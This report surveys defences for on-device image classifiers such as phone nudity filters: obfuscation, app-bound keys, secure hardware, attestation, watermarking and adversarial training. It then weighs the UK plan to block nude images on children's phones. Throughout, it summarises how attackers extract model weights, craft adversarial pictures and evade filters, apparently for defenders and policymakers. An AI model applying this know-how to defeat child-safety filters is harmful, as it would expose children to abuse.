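
| Method | Reported benefit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rename parts, hide weights and add decoy layers | Similarity to the original structure fell to 0.67 | About 1% more running time, 20% more memory and an app 3 to 60 MB larger |
| Pair up operations so that the weights are correct only in combination | Share of weights extracted fell from 98.8% to 52.5% | 28% more memory |
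| Turn the model into program code | No separate model file to find | The developer must build and ship the generated code |
| Tie the model to a key derived from the app | Stolen or altered models stop working | Startup takes about 450 milliseconds longer |
| Keep 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware | Accuracy fell to 10% without them | The phone must store and restore the secret weights |

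Mingyi Zhou's group, which had also recovered gradients from Android models, developed the method of renaming a model's parts and adding decoys. The group later found that someone could defeat this method by observing the model as it ran. It responded by developing the paired operations, which still left about half of the weights exposed.

Few of these figures show how many adversarial examples disguising the model would stop. *Mind Your Boundaries* did measure this, but a disguise that stops only slightly more than half of the attacks would hardly deter a sender who can keep trying on a local copy of the model.

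### Tying the model to a key

Authorization makes a model give correct answers only in an approved app or on an approved device. Huang and colleagues found little work on it for phones. In the system they describe, MMGuard, the developer scrambles some of the weights, and the app uses its own digital signature to derive the key that restores them. If someone moves the model to another app, the key is wrong and the predictions become useless. The app also checks the model's hash at startup and stops if the file has changed. The method worked on 37 of 43 apps.

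This could stop a careless intruder who replaces the model file, and it adds work for a sender who wants to run the model elsewhere. But the checks run inside an app on the attacker's own phone, and Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker can study or change that code, or repackage the app.

The safety filter's protection also depends on what the app does when the model doesn't run. If the app shows the picture anyway, an owner can get rid of the filter just by breaking the lock. Chrome had this problem when its classifier timed out and pages went through unchecked. An app that blocks every picture when the model doesn't run is harder to exploit, but any fault in the lock would then make it unusable for honest customers.

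### Running the model in secure hardware

The vendor can also run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is secure hardware meant to keep out even the operating system. Many phones have a TEE called TrustZone, designed by Arm. In the Offline Model Guard system, the vendor verifies the TEE and then supplies an encrypted model, which the phone decrypts only inside the TEE. Unlike ordinary file encryption, this leaves no readable copy in the memory that apps and the operating system can reach.

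A TEE can also hide the filter's score and release only the verdict. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked showed users only a label. Hiding the score would have obstructed the black-box attack on Chrome, in which researchers modified the browser to read the score, but it would not have stopped an attacker who worked from verdicts alone.

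The usual objection is that models run slowly in a TEE, because it often cannot use the phone's graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 50 times for a whole model, and *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 112 times for language models. Newer designs are much faster. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) gave the TEE controlled access to the phone's AI accelerator. According to Huang and colleagues, this delayed the start of an answer by 5% to 28% compared with unprotected use, and slowed the rest by less than 5%.

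Speed is therefore no longer a general reason to avoid TEEs, but they remain hard for developers to use. Huang and colleagues say that no widely adopted system lets an app developer put an ordinary model in a TEE without special work for different frameworks and chips. Developers can't always rely on published prototypes either. Nayan and colleagues list five purely device-based protections, of which three had public code and two could be reproduced. They also found that defences may perform worse on real models than their papers report.

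The other constraint is secure memory, which is often limited to about 128 MB. That is too little for most language models, and even for Meta's compressed guard, which is 440 MB. Many safety filters are much smaller. At 32 bits per weight, NeuralHash's 1.8 million weights would take up about 7 MB, and the 15 million weights of the LiteLMGuard prompt filter would take up about 60 MB. Both would also need working memory, but a vendor could plausibly run filters of this size entirely inside a TEE.

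### Protecting part of a larger model

When a model doesn't fit in the TEE, designers can put part of it there and leave the heavy arithmetic to the ordinary processor. This is attractive on a phone because the protected part can be small while the rest runs at full speed, but it works only if the exposed part reveals little.

Zhang and colleagues tested five designs that protect only part of a model. Some protected the first or last layers, others the largest weights, randomly chosen layers or the simple steps between layers. The attacker owned the device, could make a limited number of queries and had access to public models. Stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made from a fully protected model. With no protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate, so partial protection achieved very little. The researchers attribute this to private training, which changes weights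 throughout a model, so no small part contains everything worth hiding.

Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves a public model unchanged and adds small private components that the developer trains separately and runs in the TEE. It resisted theft as well as full protection did, with a tenth of the computation of the other partial designs.

TEESlice suits a safety filter less well, because the attacker can see which public model the vendor used. In Arakelyan and colleagues' experiment, knowing the base model was nearly as useful for making adversarial examples as full access to the target. Zhang and colleagues found that the exposed base did not help their attacks, but those attacks aimed to copy the model and identify its training data, not to fool it.

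Other designs disguise the weights before the TEE hands them to the graphics processor. If X is the input and W the private weights, the TEE needs the product XW. It could add a matrix of random numbers, R, to the weights:

X(W + R) = XW + XR

The processor computes the left-hand side without access to W, and the TEE subtracts XR. But Zhou, Li and colleagues point out that computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the TEE saves no work. Practical schemes therefore disguise W in ways that take little computation to undo, such as reordering its columns and multiplying each by a secret number.

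Lightweight schemes for disguising model weights have repeatedly failed. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that such schemes preserved a resemblance between the private weights and the public model the developer had started from. By comparing the two, the researchers recovered the private weights under five schemes. Their attack did 1.67 times as well as a black-box attack, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were not disguised. Many app developers build on public models, so a vendor can't assume that its filter would escape this kind of comparison.

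The same researchers proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues defeated it too in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026). Their reconstructed classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and the attack needed no queries to the protected model. A stronger version of the disguise made the copies less accurate but required more work inside the TEE.

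A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues reported a weakness common to several leading schemes, including LoRO. Xiong and colleagues had reported that LoRO took only 1.49 times as long to run as normal and leaked no more than a black-box model. Zhou, Li and colleagues then designed a replacement that reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to the black-box level on average. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to the new design, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. In an earlier paper, *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which schemes with security guarantees are slow and efficient ones are insecure.

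### When the attacker holds the hardware

Running the whole model in a TEE avoids these leaks, but the model's security then depends on the chip. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks on the TEEs in server processors, both requiring physical access to the machine. AMD said it planned no fix because its product does not cover physical attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel likewise says in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope.

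The companies' position is reasonable for a data centre, where the cloud provider has guards, contracts and a reputation to protect. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that customers trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack the chip physically. That trust is misplaced when a filter runs on an attacker's phone, because the attacker is the host. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a broader trend towards fast TEEs that give up resistance to physical attacks.

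Physical access can undermine attestation as well as secrecy. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that on some server chips, an attacker can extract the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge reports. Sakurai proposes that an organisation certify which machines it manages, so that others can tell those machines are in a guarded place. A filter vendor can't give that assurance about a customer's phone.

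These attacks were on server chips and don't show that phones have the same flaws. The evidence on phones comes from Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025). Ledger's security team took about three months to gain complete control of a recent MediaTek processor, used in many Android phones, that they had in their physical possession. The team did not try to extract a protected AI model. Ledger also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells hardware wallets on the argument that phones are not secure enough for storing keys. MediaTek informed the affected phone makers but said such attacks were out of scope for a chip meant for consumer products. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) also excludes invasive physical attacks, although its design is for devices outside data centres.

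Most people who want to send an unwanted picture could not carry out such an attack. But if every phone has the same filter, one capable person needs to succeed on only one phone, possibly an old one with weaker hardware, and can then share the weights. A TEE therefore makes the first sender attack harder but has much less effect on later ones. It doesn't stop an owner if the code that applies the blur is outside the TEE.

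### Making the phone prove what it is running

Attestation lets a server check a device remotely. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes App Attest, in which an app creates a key on the device and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The server sends a random value, which the device includes in its signed reply so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The server can then require a new signature with each important request.

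Android's equivalent is the Play Integrity API. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, a developer's server can use it to check whether the app is unmodified, whether the device is genuine and certified, and whether the device has recent security updates. Google leaves the response to the server, which might allow, limit or refuse the request, or require further proof.

Attestation helps only if the server has something it can withhold. Android Developers Blog (2025) suggests checking when a user signs in, generates AI content or transfers money, all of which can depend on a server. A messaging company could similarly refuse to deliver messages to an app if the phone's owner had removed its nudity filter. Once a picture is on the phone, the server can no longer withhold it, and a modified app can ignore a failed check. Offline Model Guard uses attestation earlier, withholding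 the model until the TEE has passed.

Google warns that attackers also commonly obtain valid reports from real phones and supply them to automated programs on other devices. Apple describes a similar risk, in which one compromised device supplies valid reports for many altered apps, and gives developers a count of the keys on each device to help them detect it. Google advises against relying on its service alone. It also recommends measuring results before enforcing them, so that developers can estimate how many customers a stricter rule would affect.

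Among protections that lock the device, attestation is the most effective against an owner or intruder who has modified the app or operating system. It does little against a sender, who can use a copy of the filter to develop a picture that gets past it, then send the picture from an ordinary phone. The app on that phone is unmodified, so it will pass every check. Attestation would also fail to detect a relative who uses a child's passcode to turn the filter off, because the software is still genuine.

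### Proving that someone copied the model

A watermark helps a developer show that a model is stolen. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives unusual answers to secret inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. Huang and colleagues report that THEMIS, which adds watermarks to finished mobile models, worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. The watermark succeeded more than 80% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary inputs could fall by up to 12.76% when the developer lacked labelled data.

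Watermarking prevents none of the four attacks. It can support a claim against a competitor who sells a copied filter, but a sender never has to publish the copy. Huang and colleagues add that a thief may disrupt the watermark by converting the model or altering its inputs and outputs. Watermarking also adds deliberate mistakes to the model, which is a drawback for a safety filter. If an attacker found an input that a nudity filter labels "not nude" as part of its watermark, the vendor would have created a way past its own filter.

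### Defences that still work when the model is public

Adversarial training tries to make gradients less useful instead of hiding them. During training, the developer looks for the small change to each example that would cause the largest error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In symbols, the developer seeks weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |d| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

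where x is a training picture, y its correct label, d a change no larger than ε, and L a measure of the model's error. The search makes training more expensive but adds nothing to the work the phone does later. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that considers the method light enough even for very small devices.

Training a filter on altered pictures protects it mainly against the kinds of change used in training. A filter trained against faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when someone adds a conspicuous patch. The training can also make the filter less accurate on ordinary pictures, which matters if it already raises too many false alarms.

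Retraining Chrome's image classifier on altered phishing pages gave the best result among the filters discussed so far, but nobody then attacked the retrained network. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found in their review that defence research on local models has largely ignored adversarial examples.

Frequent updates limit how long a successful attack remains useful, but only if the new model makes different mistakes, which the experiments on transfer did not test. Altering a page to fool Chrome's image classifier took about ten minutes, so even with weekly updates, a criminal could use the page for days. Updates would do more against attacks that take weeks to prepare, such as extracting a model from secure hardware.

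Giving phones different models could keep one altered picture from working everywhere. Suppose a vendor distributes k models equally, and a picture always fools the model it was made for and fools each of the others with probability t. Its chance of fooling a randomly chosen phone is

1/k + (1 − 1/k) · t

With five models and the 20% average transfer rate of the stronger attack on deepfake detectors, the chance is 36%. This figure is only illustrative, and models built on the same base would probably share more mistakes. A sender who has copies of all five could also look for a picture that fools every one, so variety helps most when some of the models are hard to obtain. Keeping models hard to obtain conflicts with Meta's practice of publicly logging every version of Scam Alert.

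A server check is most useful for decisions with serious consequences, such as reporting a user or blocking a website for everyone. The 2023 test of Chrome showed some benefit from server checks. More of the ordinary imitation login pages reached Google's blocklist under Enhanced Protection, which relies more on Google's servers, than under the standard setting.

Like Apple's secret second hash, a server check that runs only on content the phone has flagged cannot catch content that evaded the local filter. To catch it, the server would also have to check at least some of what the phone had passed as harmless. On an encrypted service, the provider would then be reading unflagged private messages.

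## The UK plan to block nude images on children's phones

Most nudity filters now on phones let the user open a blurred picture after a warning. The British government wants to remove that choice for anyone under 18 and extend the filter from a few messaging apps to the whole phone, including the camera. A filter that strict would give many teenagers a reason to attack it, and they carry the phone it runs on all day.

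### From a pledge to a planned law

The government was cautious at first. In November 2025, Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that there was "limited evidence" about how well on-device controls worked (*Internet*, 2025). A month later, *Freedom from Violence and Abuse* (2025), the UK government's strategy on violence against women and girls, adopted the aim of making it "impossible" for children to take, share or view a nude image. It set no deadline and said only that ministers were working with companies.

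On June 8, 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave companies such as Apple and Google three months to act. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* says the block would apply to existing phones and tablets as well as new ones. If the companies refused, the government would force them by law, with fines and possibly criminal liability for executives. The filters had to work without threatening privacy or collecting any data.

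The deadline passed, and on September 8 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, committed the government to legislation. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she told MPs that Apple and Google had made significant commitments, including progress on blocking pictures instead of blurring them, but that these did not match the scale of the problem. The next day, her department published the law's principles in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (DCMS, 2026). The filter must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps, and be on by default. Only adults who pass a robust age check may take, view or send nude images. Ministers will reconsider the law if the companies build all this themselves.

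Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* that officials had been told to start drafting but had no timetable. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a bill. Nandy's statement does not define a nude image, list the companies covered, name a regulator or specify how many mistakes a filter may make. The lack of an error limit matters because a filter that never missed a nude image would have to block a great many harmless ones.

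### What phones already do

Apple began checking the ages of its UK users earlier in 2026. According to Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for iCloud accounts in the UK*, Apple turns on Communication Safety for everyone under 18 and for anyone who has not proved their age. The feature covers Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and pictures that a child selects to share in some other apps. Apple also offers developers a tool for adding nudity detection to their own apps, but developers choose whether to use it (Apple, 2026).

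Nandy described Apple's system as preventing a child from receiving or sharing nude imagery on iMessage or FaceTime. According to Apple's help page, however, teenagers can continue after the warnings. In June the government had complained that Apple's detection did not cover the camera, other companies' messaging services or search. It also said existing protections often blurred pictures without blocking them.

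At least one phone on sale already comes closer to the plan. In August 2025, Vodafone began selling the HMD Fuse in the UK with HarmBlock, a filter from the British company SafeToNet (Vodafone, 2025). TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* explains that HarmBlock checks pictures as the phone prepares to display them, so it works in any app, even an encrypted one. If it detects nudity, it blocks the whole screen and closes any communication app, which ends a video call. The camera will not film nudity either, according to HMD's *World-first new smartphone designed for children blocks nude content from the camera* (2025).

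| | Where the filter works | Can a child continue after a detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Communication Safety | Apple's messaging and sharing features, and some sharing in other apps | Yes from age 13; younger children may need a parent's passcode |
| Google's warnings | Google Messages | Yes |
| HarmBlock on the HMD Fuse | The whole screen and the camera | No, according to its maker |
| The UK plan | The whole device, including the camera and all apps | No |

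HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?* reports a weighted average accuracy of "up to 95%" in SafeToNet's own tests. This figure is hard to interpret without separate rates for misses and false alarms. If a phone displayed 2,000 pictures a day, two of them nude, a filter that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would on average catch 1.9 nude pictures and block about 100 harmless ones. The real false-alarm rate is presumably much lower, or the phone would be unusable, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

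### A child who wants the filter off

A teenager who tries to get rid of the filter is carrying out an owner attack, even if a parent paid for the phone. The experiments with gradients have little relevance here, because a teenager has easier options. The flaw in Apple's Screen Time is much better evidence, because a child could exploit it from the address bar.

The age check may be easier to attack than the filter. In *DCMS*, Lewis (2026) asked Nandy what would stop a parent from letting a child use a phone under the parent's identity. Nandy replied that the government did not envisage penalties for parents, and that people would find ways around any safeguard.

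Hand-me-down phones are a related problem. In the Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the opposition's Peter Fortune said that 90% of 12-year-olds have one. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government in the Lords the next day that a parent would only have to reset the phone before passing it on. A parent who forgot might hand over a phone that still treated its user as a verified adult. Resetting also cannot add a filter to a phone that its manufacturer no longer updates.

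### An adult who coaches a child

The plan mainly targets adults who pressure children into making nude pictures of themselves. The National Crime Agency, which investigates such offences, says that many of the most serious cases begin this way, and that offenders then use the pictures for blackmail. In 2024, 91% of the child sexual abuse reports confirmed by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, contained pictures that children had made themselves.

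A warning offers a frightened child limited protection, because the child may click past it. This is the best argument for blocking images instead of blurring them. It is also an argument for putting the filter in the camera, since a server could act only after the child had sent the picture, and could not act at all on an encrypted service.

An offender could still try to steer the child to an unprotected device. The published experiments on attacking image classifiers did not measure how often that would work. They altered finished picture files on a computer, whereas a camera filter checks the scene before a file exists, so their success rates should not be used to predict what would happen to a coached child. Each extra obstacle plausibly gives some children time to stop or ask for help, but that also needs to be measured.

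The coach may live with the child and be the adult who passed the age check. Apple can alert parents when someone enters the Screen Time passcode on a child's device. This might expose a relative who had learned the passcode, but it would not help if the coach were a parent.

### A sender who prepares the picture

Technical research is most relevant to the case of an adult who alters a nude picture so that a child's phone will display it. As with SafetyCore, a determined sender with a copy of the filter could probably get some pictures through, although the researchers who fooled SafetyCore only showed that it could be made to flag pictures without nudity.

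A national requirement might make such work more rewarding, because most British children would have a filter from one of two companies. But a filter that checks the screen classifies the picture after the app has resized and compressed it, and nobody has published a test of how well faint alterations survive this processing.

A successful sender harms a child by exposing them to an unwanted picture but does not obtain a picture of the child, so the plan's main protection against blackmail remains intact. The ban on collecting data would keep the company from noticing failed attempts unless children reported them.

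### A phone outside the system

Some children will have a phone from abroad, a device with modified software or an old laptop. The June announcement says legislation could cover retailers as well as operating system makers, but it doesn't explain how the rules would apply to someone who replaces the operating system.

Agyemang and Asante edited Apple's models on a virtual iPhone with its protections removed, so their work is relevant to an altered phone but provides little evidence about an ordinary one. The months-long attack on a phone's processor is even weaker evidence of what a teenager would do. Attestation could help an online service refuse an altered phone, but it wouldn't stop the phone's camera from taking pictures, because the camera works without a server.

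Richard Pursey, SafeToNet's chief executive, says in TechRadar's *Apple's new Child Safety features* that HarmBlock is "tamper-proof" and that children cannot circumvent it, but he cites no independent test. Even if nobody can remove the filter, it can still miss content it should block, as SafeToNet's *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* acknowledges.

### How much an imperfect filter can prevent

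Suppose a share d of attempts comes from people who know how to evade the filter. If it stops a share c of ordinary attempts and a share a of theirs, the total share it stops is

(1 − d) · c + d · a

Proof that experts can defeat a filter does not make the filter useless. In an invented example where 5% of attempts come from determined evaders, a filter that stops none of those attempts and 90% of the rest would still stop 85.5% overall.

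The share of attempts that use a bypass, d, may grow, because a single expert can publish a method for others to use. If half of all attempts used it, the same filter would stop only 45%. Stopping an attempt also may not prevent harm, because the person may try again on another device.

### Whether the filter should exist

Better engineering could partly answer the objection that people will evade the filter. Privacy specialists raise another objection, which would apply even to a perfect filter. They warn that the plan means scanning on the device, as The Next Web reports, and that software able to inspect every picture could later scan for other things.

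Lord Young of Acton, who directs the Free Speech Union, argued in the Lords debate that such capabilities never stay within their original scope (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lloyd answered that the plan was about nudity on children's phones and that verified adults could switch the filter off. That is true of the present plan, but a later government could change it. iOS 27 already extends Apple's own filter to cover gore and violence as well as nudity. Few parents would object to that addition, but it shows that a filter is technically easy to widen once it is in place.

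Supporters can reply that a filter that reports nothing is much less dangerous than Apple's abandoned scanning plan, because a false alarm blocks a picture but does not start an investigation. That safeguard lasts only as long as the ban on collecting data, so the ban would be worth writing into the law itself.

Under the government's principles, adults who cannot or will not prove their age would also be unable to take or view lawful nude pictures on their own phones. When Apple introduced its age checks, heise online's *Nudity and web filters, app lock* reported that ordinary debit cards did not work and that British passports apparently did not either.

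Addressing one objection makes the other harder to address. A filter that owners cannot remove addresses the concern about evasion, but it also leaves owners with no defence if a government later changes what the filter looks for.

### What a regulator would have to measure

To judge how the filter performs in ordinary use, a regulator would need separate miss and false-alarm rates, measured on pictures like those children take and receive. SafeToNet's list of difficult conditions, which includes blur, cropping, poor lighting and glare, would be a sensible starting point for the tests. The rates should also be broken down by skin tone, age and harmless subjects such as swimming or medical pictures, because a filter can have a good average and still fail one group badly.

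The test would have to be large. If a filter makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen harmless pictures, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pictures without an error. At 2,000 pictures a day, a filter with even that rate would wrongly block one picture every five days on average.

Two existing assessments are partial models for such tests. AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026) requires products to block at least 95% of pornographic websites with no false alarms on child-friendly ones, and two of the four products submitted passed. It measures how products perform during ordinary browsing, when nobody is trying to get around the filter. Narayan (2026), in *Internet*, reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, judges age checks on accuracy, robustness,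 reliability and fairness. The same criteria would suit a nudity filter.

Testers should measure performance against determined attackers separately, because adding those results to the ordinary figures would hide them. They should have the phone and a copy of the model, as a real attacker could. The regulator should record how often they succeed using only the phone's normal functions, after altering the phone, and by sending a picture prepared to fool the model through a real app. It should also record the time and skill required, and whether the method works on other phones and after the next update. Publishing the success rates but not the methods would inform Parliament without helping offenders.

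Testers could use pictures of consenting adults, but those would not show how well the filter recognises pictures of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts already handle illegal material, might be able to run that part of the test without releasing any images.

Laboratory rates would still not measure whether children were safer. DCMS reports that a service children can use to have their pictures removed received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025. A regulator could track whether that number falls once phones have the filter, but it would also have to ask children directly, since a fall might only mean that fewer victims were reporting it.
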